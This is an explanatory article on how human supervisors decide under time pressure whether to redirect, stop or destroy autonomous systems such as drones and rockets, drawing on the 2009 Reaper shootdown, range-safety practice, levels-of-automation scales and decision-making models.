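# How people choose quickly between redirecting, stopping and destroying an autonomous system

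## The decision and where it arises

A person who supervises an autonomous system sometimes has only minutes or seconds to decide whether to let it carry on, redirect it, stop it or destroy it. An autonomous system here means a machine, such as a drone, cruise missile, rocket or driverless car, that steers itself for long stretches. The operator is the person who supervises the system and can intervene. An option is something the operator could have the system do, or could do to it (military writers say "course of action"). The study of such choices belongs to human factors, the field concerned with how well people and equipment fit together, and much of the research comes from military, space and aviation work.

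One such choice arose on 13 September 2009, when the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone with a 66-foot wingspan, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. According to the Air Force's brief official release, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote northern area, and it hit the side of a mountain. Nobody reported civilian injuries or damage.

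More details came out in 2010, when WikiLeaks published a large archive of military reports. *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article on the archive by Chivers, Gall and colleagues, reports that the Reaper had lost its satellite link to a pilot at a base in the United States, who tried repeatedly to regain control and got no response. As a last resort, commanders ordered an F-15E fighter to shoot the drone down before it reached Tajikistan. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area, and the jet fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. The link then came back, too late to save the aircraft, so the controllers steered it into a mountainside.

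In *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett told Harwood that no Reaper had crashed from loss of control before. He declined to speculate on the cause. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes him as saying that the order to fire was "only made after exhausting all options to establish positive control".

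None of these accounts lists the options, but the events imply them. While the link was down, the pilot could keep trying to restore it. Commanders could let the drone fly on into Tajikistan or have a fighter shoot it down, and if they chose to shoot, they also had to decide where. Redirecting the drone, the mildest intervention, required the link that had failed. After the missile hit and the link returned, the controllers could redirect the drone again, but only to choose where it crashed.

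### Other machines, other menus

A rocket that leaves its planned path can't stop and wait or circle. Range safety officers, who protect the public during a launch, mostly have to choose between letting it fly on and flight termination, which means ending the flight with explosives or by cutting the thrust.

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, examines the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy was still designing at the time. Commanders would be able to redirect the missile in flight or leave it circling until a target appeared. The Navy anticipated launching up to 128 missiles in a single strike, so an operator, whom earlier Tomahawks had not needed, might have to choose one missile out of dozens for an unexpected target.

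A drone that loses its link normally follows instructions stored on board, and its operator may be able to do little except wait. Waiting doesn't always work. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes an MQ-1 Predator, a smaller relative of the Reaper, that lost contact four months before the Reaper did and never returned to base. Nobody located a crash site. The decision whether to destroy a drone can also arise after it is on the ground. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes a crew that flew a Reaper without power for nearly ten minutes in 2025 before making a forced landing. US forces then destroyed the drone.

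If a drone intrudes on protected airspace, the people who must decide how to respond usually have no control over it. They can watch it, try to jam or capture it, or shoot it down, and they may not know why it is there.

Driverless vehicles pose a milder version of the problem. When the software can't interpret a scene, the vehicle can request help from a remote person. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) gives a traffic officer's gestures as an example of something computer vision handled very badly at the time. The car has often already stopped when it requests help, so the remote person has more time than a range safety officer, although a stopped car can also be a hazard.

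### Supervisory control

Most of these jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which the machine works continuously and a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. The exception is the defender facing someone else's drone, though that person may well be supervising an automated defence. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a stricter definition, based on whether a person or a computer closes the control loop. A control loop is the cycle of measuring a vehicle's state, working out a correction, applying it and measuring again. A pilot flying by hand is part of that cycle. In supervisory control, a computer runs the cycle through its own sensors and actuators, while the operator sets the starting conditions, receives information from the computer and makes occasional adjustments.

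The operator knows the vehicle mainly through what the computer displays, and the job shifts from steering to judging. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that this does not eliminate human error, because a supervisory system still depends on people's decisions. They also considered experienced participants essential for research, but many later experimenters have had to use students instead.

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe a US Defense Department plan to have one person, aided by a suite of automation, oversee several vehicles and missions, where two or three people had run a single vehicle. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and concluded that the displays then in use did not meet even existing needs. Better vehicles alone won't fix this, since future supervisors will have the same attention and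 memory as today's operators.

### Four steps

An intervention has four steps: noticing the problem, producing options, comparing them and carrying one out. The steps can overlap, and an operator may return to an earlier one, but they fail in different ways and different tools help with each.

Even an excellent tool for comparing options doesn't help an operator who notices the problem too late to use any of them. In the Reaper case there were two things to notice, the loss of the link and the course towards the border, and the course forced the decision. Noticing also gets harder the longer nothing happens. Cummings puts the limit of sustained, focused attention at about 20 to 30 minutes, but the operator's job consists largely of watching a machine work properly.

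The missile case shows the whole sequence. Cummings and Guerlain mapped it with a decision ladder, a diagram that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen developed in the 1970s. One leg of the ladder goes up through analysis of the situation to the judgment at the top, and the other goes down through implementation.

- An alert announces a new target, and the operator looks at where the missiles and targets are. This is noticing.
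- Somebody, or some program, finds the candidate missiles: those with enough fuel to reach the target, the correct warhead and so on. This is producing options.
- The operator evaluates the candidates and predicts the consequences of using each, perhaps going round several times. This is comparing.
- The operator works out the retargeting procedure and executes it. This is carrying out.

If a superior's order names the missile, the operator has nothing to compare and goes straight to the commands.

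*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the process differently, into four functions that a machine could take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. It does not list producing options as a separate function. For hurried choices, it is worth separating producing options from selecting one, because a computer can list the options without indicating which is best.

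### Ten levels of automation

The machine can do more or less of this. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its levels of automation range from the person doing everything to the machine deciding and acting alone. The table below condenses the wording that Cummings and Guerlain took from a 1998 revision. The right-hand column, added here, sorts the levels by who does the comparing.

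| Level | What the computer does | Who compares the options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | The person, who also has to think of them |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The person |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The person, among those that remain |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The computer; the person can check |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The computer; the person can check |
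| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in time | The computer; the person can check until time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The computer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The computer |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The computer |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The computer |

At levels 1 to 3, the person compares the options, although at level 3 the computer has already eliminated some. At levels 4 and 5, the computer recommends one option as best or ranks several. The person still has the final say, but their task is now to check one option rather than compare several. Whether people actually check is an empirical question. Cummings and Guerlain feared that operators at levels 5 and 6 often wouldn't, because they would have skipped the earlier steps and might accept the missile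 the computer selected whether or not it was the right one. This is over-reliance, or automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation when available evidence shows it to be wrong.

The boundaries between the levels are unclear. A computer that offers the best three missiles fits the scale's wording for level 3, but Cummings and Guerlain place it at level 4. The scale also doesn't specify whether the rejected options stay on the screen at level 4, which makes a large difference to anyone trying to check the computer's suggestion. Cummings reports a more basic criticism, that such scales divide authority between person and computer but barely address how the two might work together. She defends them as a shared vocabulary for designers, never meant as rigid design criteria.

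A single level of automation is too coarse a description of a whole system, because the level can differ from step to step. For the Tomahawk, Cummings and Guerlain wanted at least level 7 for finding candidate missiles. Searching 128 missiles for fuel and warhead is laborious and follows fixed rules, and the operator loses nothing by skipping it. They wanted much less automation for choosing among the candidates, because the operator might know something the algorithm could not take into account. For example, an intelligence agency might have told the operator to expect another target soon, which could be a reason to hold a particular missile back.

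The roles can also be reversed, with the person choosing and the machine executing. Cummings recounts that when an airliner lost its engines over New York in 2009, the captain decided to ditch in the Hudson River. The flight computer then trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal glide speed, which pilots find difficult to hold by hand.

A highly automated last step can cause problems when control passes between the system and a person. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes a Reaper drone that touched down normally in August 2023 and lost its uplink seconds later. A stored program set the engine to full power and the drone took off again, while a loud beep and a red warning alerted the crew to the lost link. This response was at roughly level 7 automation. The link returned six seconds after liftoff, and control automatically went back to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still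 at idle.

### Speed, accuracy and what can't be undone

Speed matters because the operator loses options over time. A missile burns the fuel it would need to reach another target, and once the 2009 Reaper crossed the border, it could only have been shot down over another country. But the operator may misjudge what the machine is doing or what an intervention will achieve, and comparing the options more carefully takes time in which some of them may be lost.

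Cummings argues that under time pressure, a robust, good-enough solution found quickly is often preferable to an optimal one that takes long to compute and may rest on wrong assumptions. That seems right for choices the operator can revise. If a drone circles when it could safely have carried on, the mistake wastes fuel and a few minutes, and the operator can correct it. Circling, or stopping in a safe place, is a holding action, a reversible step that gives the operator time before a final choice. Destroying the drone is irreversible, so later information cannot help correct a mistake, and the case for a slower, more careful comparison is stronger.

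Whether a decision can be reversed depends on timing as well as on the option chosen. An operator who redirects a missile can turn it back toward its first target only while it has enough fuel to get there. Letting a system continue feels like postponing the decision, and it is, until the system reaches a point from which nobody can bring it back.

The Reaper's commanders tried the reversible options before the irreversible one, and the link returned only after the missile had hit. Waiting a little longer might have saved the $13 million aircraft, but they could not have known that the link would return. If it hadn't, an armed drone would have flown unguided into Tajikistan.

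## How much time there is, and when to act

The runaway Reaper of 2009 had a border ahead of it, and most interventions have some boundary of the same kind: the edge of a town, the airspace around an airport, the point at which a missile no longer has the fuel to turn back. An operator can't spend all the time before the boundary on deciding, because other things have to fit into it too. The time budget is what those other things leave over:

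time budget = time to the boundary − detection − signal delay − execution − safety margin

Detection runs from the start of the fault until the operator is sure enough of it to act. Signal delay is the time data take to reach the operator plus the time a command takes to reach the machine. Execution lasts until the command has had its full effect, which for an explosion means until the last debris has landed. For the Reaper, it also included getting a fighter into position. The margin allows for errors in the other four figures.

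Some options take longer to execute than others, so they stop being available at different times. If a drone will reach a town in a minute, the operator can work out how long they have to decide only if they also know how long each option takes.

### A worked example

Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres per second develops a fault 1,800 metres from the edge of a populated area. It will get there in 60 seconds. The operator needs 10 seconds to confirm the fault. A redirect takes 15 seconds to show whether it has worked, and destruction takes 15 seconds from the command to the end of the debris fall. (The numbers are invented, they already include signal delay, and the margin is zero for now.)

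The debris has to be down by second 60, so the operator must order destruction by second 45. If they want to try a redirect first and keep destruction as a fallback, they must begin the redirect by second 30 to know by second 45 whether it has worked. Confirming the fault took the first 10 seconds, which leaves 20 seconds to compare the options.

Without the fallback, the operator could begin a redirect as late as second 45 and would have 35 seconds to compare the options. Keeping the fallback shortens that by 15 seconds. This is usually worthwhile, because trying the redirect shows whether the drone still obeys, which the operator can't learn by thinking longer.

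The example leaves no time at second 45 for studying the result, so the operator needs a rule beforehand, such as destroying the drone if it hasn't turned by then. If they need 3 seconds to read the display, they have to start the redirect by second 27. The example also leaves little room for debris. At second 45 the drone is 450 metres from the edge, and a fragment that kept the drone's full forward speed for 15 seconds would land exactly on it. Air resistance slows most fragments, but wind or the explosion itself could carry some further. Even a 5-second margin cuts the time for comparing to 15 seconds.

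Doubling the drone's speed cuts that time by much more than half. At 60 metres per second, the drone reaches the edge in 30 seconds, and the operator must order destruction by second 15, 5 seconds after confirming the fault. A redirect with a fallback would have to begin at second 0, before anyone knew that something was wrong.

If the operator orders a holding action and the drone starts circling, the time to the boundary stops shrinking. Holding also takes time to execute, but if the drone doesn't respond, the operator has at least learned that a redirect probably won't work either.

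### How likely must the harm be?

At second 45 the operator may still not know whether the drone would hurt anybody. Whether to destroy it anyway depends on three numbers. V is how bad it would be to destroy the drone needlessly, H is how bad the harm would be if nobody prevented it, and p is the probability of harm if the drone flies on.

- Destroying the drone costs V, whatever would have happened otherwise.
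- Letting it fly on costs nothing if no harm follows. If harm does follow, the cost is V + H, because the crash destroys the drone as well. On average, flying on costs p(V + H).

Destruction is the cheaper choice when V is less than p(V + H), which is to say when

p > V/(V + H)

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as losing the drone, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

This probability follows from valuing the harm at 50 drones, though it looks alarmingly low. An operator who always destroyed drones at exactly this probability would destroy about 50 harmless ones for each one that would have hurt somebody, but each decision would still be right given what the operator knew at the time.

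The rule doesn't need a precise value for H. If H is 25V the threshold is about 4%, and if H is 100V it is about 1%, so two people whose estimates of the harm differ fourfold will still agree about what to do when p is 10%. Over empty desert, where H might be no larger than V, the threshold rises to 50%. Estimating p is harder, because nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 4% chance by looking at a screen for a few seconds.

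So far the rule assumes that the debris hurts nobody. Let D be the average harm that it does. Destruction then costs V + D, and the threshold becomes

p > (V + D)/(V + H)

If the debris has a 10% chance of causing the full harm H, D is 5V and the threshold rises from 2% to about 12%. If the debris would do as much harm as the intact vehicle, destroying it is never worthwhile.

Concern about debris has affected decisions about whether to destroy a rocket. A 2023 article by Jonathan O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America* describes a Chinese Long March rocket that veered off course just after launch in 1996 and crashed near a village. The Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket carried a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings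 near the launch site.

The debris risk can also change from one second to the next. In 2018 an Ariane 5 launched from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou. Destroying it at that moment would have risked dropping debris on the town. The rocket later put both its satellites into orbit, though not the intended one.

A redirect that may work also raises the threshold. Suppose it works with probability r and there is no longer time for a fallback. Redirecting then costs p(1 − r)(V + H) on average, and destruction is better only if

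p > V/((1 − r)(V + H))

If H is 50V, a redirect that works 80% of the time raises the threshold fivefold, to about 10%. If the redirect works more than about 98% of the time, the operator should try it even when harm would be certain without it.

While there is still time for a fallback, the operator doesn't need the formula. In the drone example, trying a redirect before second 30 beats immediate destruction at any value of p, because at worst the operator destroys the drone 15 seconds later and loses the same V. This assumes that the redirect can't make matters worse, that the destruct command will still get through later, and that the debris is no more dangerous closer to the town. If any of these assumptions looks doubtful, destroying the drone early may be justified.

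### How a range safety officer decides

A range safety officer has only seconds to choose between letting a rocket fly on and destroying it, and can take no interim action to gain more time. Launch ranges therefore do most of the comparison between the two options before launch.

When a rocket relies on a destruct command from the ground, the "mission flight control officer" alone decides whether to send it, based on "real-time events, mission rules, all available data sources, and sound judgment", according to the safety instruction of Space Systems Command (2022). This part of the US Space Force runs the launch ranges at Cape Canaveral in Florida and Vandenberg in California.

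The officer watches the rocket's present position and its predicted impact point, which is where it would come down if its thrust stopped now. The impact point usually matters more, because a rocket keeps moving after its engines stop, and one that is still over the sea may already have enough speed to land on a coast.

The simplest calculation of the impact point ignores air resistance. The Range Commanders Council's *Presentation of Missile Flight Information* (1977), a survey of seven American test ranges, describes more complete calculations that allow for air resistance, wind, the missile's sharpest possible turn and the speed at which an explosion would throw the pieces. These produce a footprint on the map instead of a point. Computers of the time took so long to calculate a footprint that the ranges updated it less often than a point.

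Other data can give an earlier warning. A loss of thrust shows up immediately in the rocket's velocity, and a guidance fault may show up in the direction the rocket is pointing before it strays from its path.

The predicted impact point moves across a map on which safety analysts have drawn destruct lines. They work outwards-in from the places they have to protect:

- An impact limit line marks how far dangerous debris may reach.
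- Analysts calculate how widely the debris would scatter if the rocket broke up, and draw the destruct line far enough inside the limit that the pieces would fall short of it.
- They also allow for old data. Space Systems Command requires launch companies that supply their own tracking equipment to measure the delay between receiving data and displaying them, so that the destruct lines can take account of it. Delays under 250 milliseconds are generally acceptable.

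The delay matters because the impact point can move much faster than the rocket. If it is moving at 4 kilometres per second, a picture that is a quarter of a second old shows it a kilometre behind its current position. The analysts have in effect already subtracted some of the delays from the time available and drawn the result on the map as a distance. Some rockets have to pass over protected areas to reach orbit. For these, the analysts leave a gap in the line, called a gate, through which the impact point of a normally performing rocket may pass.

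During the flight, the officer mainly compares a moving point with a fixed line. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) describes this task at Wallops, NASA's launch site in Virginia. On one display, the officer must act if the impact point crosses the destruct line. On the other, which shows the rocket's present position, the officer must act if the rocket's track becomes parallel to the line. The officers keep printed copies of the mission rules within reach because the rules differ from launch to launch.

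Space Systems Command wants those rules to cover three situations in particular:

- Reliable data confirm that the rocket has broken a safety criterion, most obviously because its impact point has crossed a destruct line.
- The rocket is flying erratically or has strayed badly. It hasn't crossed a line, but the officer judges that letting it continue may be too dangerous.
- Nobody knows how the rocket is performing, and it could reach a protected area.

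Only the first is close to mechanical, and even there, under the instruction's definition of a destruct line, the officer is merely "authorized" to end the flight. The second is explicitly a matter of judgment.

If data are lost, the officer has the green number, or green time, which analysts worked out in advance. It is the shortest time in which a rocket under thrust could go from normal flight to endangering a protected area. If the green number is 6 seconds when the data stop, the rocket could become a danger as soon as 6 seconds later, though it is probably still on course. Null and colleagues specified that a new display at Wallops should automatically start counting down the green time when data disappear, show the officer when to destroy the rocket, and stop the countdown if the data return.

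If the value of p is low, a rule like this will inevitably destroy some healthy rockets. On the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017, contact failed after four minutes and a safety officer ended the flight at 224 kilometres altitude. According to O'Callaghan, the company later traced the loss of contact to a programming error in ground equipment, which the officer couldn't have known about.

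Misleading data are worse than missing data because they don't start a countdown. Space Systems Command therefore requires that no single fault in company-supplied tracking can make an errant rocket look normal. One example it gives is forward prediction, in which software fills gaps in the data by assuming the rocket is still doing what it was doing before. The software could keep drawing a smooth track after the rocket has turned.

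### Three to five seconds

The usual figure for how long an officer has is three to five seconds, but sources differ on whether this is the time available or the time a person typically takes to react. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a trade article about termination equipment, gives it as the time available to abort a flight. The article says that sending the command takes up part of this, leaving 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide. Brian Hall of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center told O'Callaghan that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide. *European Autonomous Flight Termination Systems Based in Smart Avionics* (2024), a conference paper, also treats the figure as a typical human reaction time.

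If officers have three to five seconds and need three to five seconds, they have no time to spare, and some will be late.

The figure of three to five seconds is an estimate a NASA official gave to a journalist. The 2.5-second figure has weaker support, because Mobility Engineering doesn't say who measured it or how. In NASA's human-factors assessment of Wallops, Null and colleagues write only that safety staff must act "often within seconds". O'Callaghan's account of a 1998 Titan IV launch fits the longer figure. The rocket lost control about 40 seconds after liftoff, and the range sent the destruct command at 45 seconds. But the first time is approximate, and the interval includes more than one person's judgment. It seems safest to treat 2.5 seconds as a rule of thumb, and to conclude only that the officer has time to recognise a situation the rules describe and hardly any time to work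 out what to do in a new one.

### Termination without a person

Sometimes a person has no time to act. The Range Commanders Council noted in 1977 that some missiles might turn too sharply for manual protection. The officer's display could then be used only to monitor an automatic system.

In autonomous flight termination, a unit on the rocket decides whether to end the flight. Simpson's NASA presentation, *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, describes a self-contained unit with duplicate processors. The unit gets the rocket's position and motion from satellite navigation and from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and checks these data against rules that range safety officials have chosen. According to NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019), people build the rule set before flight, and the unit ends the flight if the rocket violates a rule. People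 still clear the rocket for launch and check that the unit has the correct rules loaded.

The unit compares where the rocket is going with where the rules allow it to go, much as the officer does. The main difference is speed. Hall puts the unit's decision "at the millisecond level". Most of the signal delay also disappears, because the data doesn't need to reach the ground and no command needs to come back.

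An autonomous unit greatly changes the job of the people on the ground, as Space Systems Command's display requirements show. When an officer may have to send the destruct command, a display delay of less than a quarter of a second is generally acceptable. When the rocket carries an autonomous unit, a delay of almost 5 seconds should be acceptable for most launches, with a new data point every 2.5 seconds. That is fast enough for people to see that a rocket has failed and work out where the debris fell, but far too slow to help them prevent the failure from hurting anyone.

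Quicker reactions were one reason for the change from ground destruct commands to onboard units. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, which describes an early version flown on a small research rocket in April 2006, also lists lower costs and the ability to launch from places without range safety equipment. For the ranges, cost and launch tempo seem to have mattered at least as much as reaction time. Stephen Purdy, then commander at Cape Canaveral, estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that a launch with a ground destruct command involves about 16 range systems, compared with about five for a launch with an onboard unit. The Space Force expected to free 13 people once every launch company had switched.

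The old arrangement also limited how often rockets could fly. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, told O'Callaghan that setting up the ground systems for a different rocket often took 72 hours. The onboard unit keeps working beyond the horizon, where ground antennas lose contact. When several boosters return to Earth at once, each can carry its own unit. SpaceX flew the first Falcon 9 with an autonomous system from Cape Canaveral in 2017. Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the launch for the Air Force, remembered it as "very tense", although he had seen the test data and trusted the system.

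Sources differ on what the United States now requires. In 2019, Null and colleagues reported that the Air Force had ordered Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg to switch from ground commands in 2022, while Wallops and other Defense Department ranges could keep using them. Air & Space Forces Magazine later gave the deadline as 2025, under a Space Force initiative to modernise its ranges. According to Mobility Engineering, any vehicle launching from a federal site from 2025 must carry an autonomous unit.

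That last version looks too broad. Space Systems Command's instruction, which dates from December 2022 and was still a current reference in January 2026, contains procedures for both methods, including all the duties of the officer who sends a ground command. The best reading for 2026 is that the Space Force requires autonomous termination as a matter of policy at its two main ranges, but that its written safety rules still allow a person to send a destruct command. There is little evidence that every federal site requires autonomous termination.

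The drawback of replacing the officer is that the onboard unit can act only on facts that somebody anticipated and turned into a rule. An officer can judge that a rocket is behaving dangerously even if it hasn't crossed a destruct line, but the unit can do so only where analysts have defined "dangerously" in advance. It can't take account of a boat that has just strayed under the flight path, or reconsider a destruct line that someone drew in the wrong place. When their instruments conflict, officers at Wallops turn to live video of the launch pad, whereas the unit has only its sensors.

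How much the loss of human judgment matters depends on how much time there is. An officer with 2.5 seconds to judge can't weigh many unforeseen facts either, and people make mistakes that an onboard unit wouldn't. The Electron might well have survived with an onboard unit, which wouldn't have relied on the faulty ground equipment. For rockets close to the launch site, the loss of human judgment is probably small and the gain in speed is large.

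The argument for writing rules in advance is much weaker when there are minutes to decide. The commanders who dealt with the 2009 Reaper had to consider a foreign border, the chance of regaining the link, and the ground below. No rule written before take-off would have covered all of that well.

A drone's flight can also be ended without explosives. Mobility Engineering describes a commercial version of the unit, made by Sagrad, that can shut off the motor so the drone comes down away from people. This scatters much less debris, which lowers D and makes termination easier to justify. The unit can also accept several kinds of command from a remote pilot, who may be able to correct the fault or change the route instead.

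### Starship's 40 seconds

Autonomous termination shortens the time needed to decide, but not the time between the command and its effect. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the delay came after the command.

A little over two minutes after liftoff, Starship and its booster began a planned turn so that they could separate, but they kept turning. According to company statements collected by O'Callaghan, the onboard system issued a destruct command automatically and all the detonators fired as expected. The vehicle tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds before breaking up, although the explosion should have opened the tanks and destroyed it almost at once.

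Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rupturing the tanks took "way too long" and that the system needed a much longer detonating cord. He also thought the thicker air lower down had probably helped break the vehicle apart. When O'Callaghan wrote, no official account of the failure was public, so it remains unclear how much of the destruction the explosives caused. The pieces fell into the Gulf of Mexico.

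The unit had saved perhaps three to five seconds by deciding faster than a person, but the vehicle then took about 40 seconds to break up. With a 40-second delay added, destroying the drone in the earlier example would take 55 seconds in all. The operator would have to order it by second 5, before anyone had confirmed the fault, and could no longer fall back on it if another option failed.

The threshold stays the same even if the destruct system sometimes fails outright, because a failed attempt leaves the drone flying, just as if the operator had done nothing. With H at 50V and harmless debris, a command that fails half the time is still worth sending once p exceeds about 2%. But the risk of failure gives the operator more reason to send it early, while there is still time to see whether it has worked and to send it again or warn people on the ground.

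## How people choose under time pressure

The operator in the drone example had 20 seconds to compare the options. Two groups of researchers have studied decisions made this quickly, and their findings differ. Laboratory researchers give people a fixed set of options and measure how fast and how well they choose. Field researchers ask firefighters, pilots and naval officers about decisions they made at work, and report that experts rarely compare options.

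### Choosing between two options

Suppose the operator only has to judge whether a drone is leaving its course or the wind is just pushing it about. One position reading is weak evidence. More readings would help, but each one takes time.

Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person adds up evidence until there is enough of it. The running total starts at zero. Evidence for one answer raises it, evidence for the other lowers it, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold at +a or −a. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a speed v, called the drift, which is higher when the evidence is clearer. Random noise of strength s also pushes the total up and down, and sometimes carries it to the wrong threshold. The model gives two formulas:

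error rate = 1/(1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

Both formulas have a fairly simple explanation. When the total reaches a threshold, the odds that the answer is correct are exp(2va/s²) to 1. If v, s and a all equal 1, that is about 7.4 to 1, and the person is wrong 12% of the time. This means that 88% of decisions end at the correct threshold, +1, and 12% at −1, which puts the average end point at 0.76. The total moves at an average speed of 1, so it takes 0.76 units of time to get there. (The units are arbitrary until somebody fits the model to real reaction times.)

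The table shows what happens when the threshold or the drift changes and the noise stays at 1.

| | Drift v | Threshold a | Errors | Mean decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| Half the threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| Double the threshold | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1.93 |
| Double the drift | 2 | 1 | 2% | 0.48 |
| A tenth of the drift | 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 1.00 |

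Halving the threshold cuts decision time by more than two-thirds but more than doubles the errors. A person in a hurry can lower the threshold but has little control over the drift, which depends on the evidence. Clearer evidence makes decisions both faster and more accurate, which changing the threshold can't do.

In the last row, the evidence is so weak that the person takes a third longer than in the starting case and does barely better than guessing. How much this matters depends on why the evidence is weak. Two landing sites may be hard to tell apart because they are about equally good, so either choice is fine. But if the operator can't tell whether a drone is going to hit a town, a wrong answer could be disastrous, and studying the same poor data for longer improves accuracy only slowly. Trying a redirect, as in the earlier example, would at least supply new evidence.

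*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the mathematics of quick decisions to the Second World War, when George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently worked out a rule for when to stop collecting observations. For a given error rate, no other rule reaches a decision faster on average. A model based on this rule also fits how people perform in simple tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In monkeys doing the dot task, certain neurons fire increasingly fast, and the moment they reach a fixed rate predicts the animal's response.

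Reaction times in these tasks have a long tail of slow responses, which the model reproduces. A plan based on the average reaction time therefore doesn't allow enough time for the slow responses.

Equal thresholds make sense only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. If the harm would be 50 times as bad as losing the drone, the operator should need much less evidence to destroy it than to let it fly on. The model can represent this by starting the total closer to the threshold for destroying the drone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as an initial leaning towards one option. It also includes a "nondecision time" for taking in the options and moving a hand, which the formulas above leave out.

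Most operational choices fit the model poorly in other ways. The operator may have four options, or none until somebody thinks of one. The evidence comes from several instruments, and the operator has to choose which to look at. The quality of the evidence can change from one second to the next, and an option may disappear while the total is still building. The options may also differ on several criteria, which a single running total doesn't capture well.

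### Shortcuts when there are several criteria

Suppose a failing drone can still reach a lake, a field or an airfield. The operator marks each out of 10 on three criteria and gives each criterion a weight for its importance. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Safety of people (weight 5) | Chance of getting there (weight 3) | Chance of saving the drone (weight 2) | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
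| Lake | 10 | 3 | 1 | 61 |
| Field | 8 | 7 | 5 | 71 |
| Airfield | 4 | 9 | 10 | 67 |

There are several ways to choose among them:

- Weighing everything means multiplying each mark by its weight and adding up. The field wins.
- Equal weighting skips the multiplication and just adds the marks. The airfield wins with 23.
- Elimination by aspects takes one criterion at a time, starting with the most important, and drops every option below some minimum. With a minimum of 5, safety rules out the airfield, the chance of getting there rules out the lake, and the field is left.
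- The lexicographic rule looks only at the most important criterion, unless there is a tie. The lake wins.

I chose numbers here on which the rules disagree.

 

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, programmed ten strategies into a computer to find out how much accuracy such shortcuts usually lose. They broke each strategy into small steps, such as reading a value, comparing two values or multiplying, and ran it on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, with two to eight options and two to eight criteria. In some conditions, the program had to stop after 150, 100 or 50 steps and pick an option. A strategy scored 1 if it did as well as weighing everything with no step limit, and 0 if it did no better than picking at random.

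| Strategy | Similar weights, no limit | Similar weights, 50 steps | Very unequal weights, no limit | Very unequal weights, 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighing everything | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal weighting | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Lexicographic rule | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

With no time limit, the best shortcut did nearly as well as weighing everything, for about half the effort or less. Under the tightest limit, weighing everything was the worst of the four strategies. It took 28 steps for two options and two criteria, but 400 for eight of each, so when time ran out, some options had been studied thoroughly and others not at all. With elimination by aspects, every option had at least been checked on the most important criterion. Payne and colleagues concluded that a quick, rough look at all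 the options beats a careful look at a few.

These scores come from problems in which one option could be worse than another on every criterion. When the researchers removed such options, the score for equal weighting fell from 0.89 to 0.41 in problems where the criteria had similar weights and there was no time limit. A computer that filters out the obviously bad options therefore leaves the operator with a harder choice, on which some shortcuts work much less well.

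In the simulation, every step takes the same amount of time. People presumably take longer to multiply two numbers than to read one, so the simulation may well make the strategy of weighing everything look better than it is.

### Students against the clock

Payne and colleagues then tested whether people change strategy when they are short of time. Sixteen Duke University students each made 40 choices among four gambles. Each gamble had four possible payoffs, and the same four probabilities applied to all the gambles, so a probability worked much like the weight of a criterion. The screen hid the 20 numbers behind boxes. A box opened only while the mouse pointer was on it, so the computer could record which numbers each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Half the choices had a 15-second limit and the rest had none. In pilot tests, students without a limit had taken about 50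 seconds.

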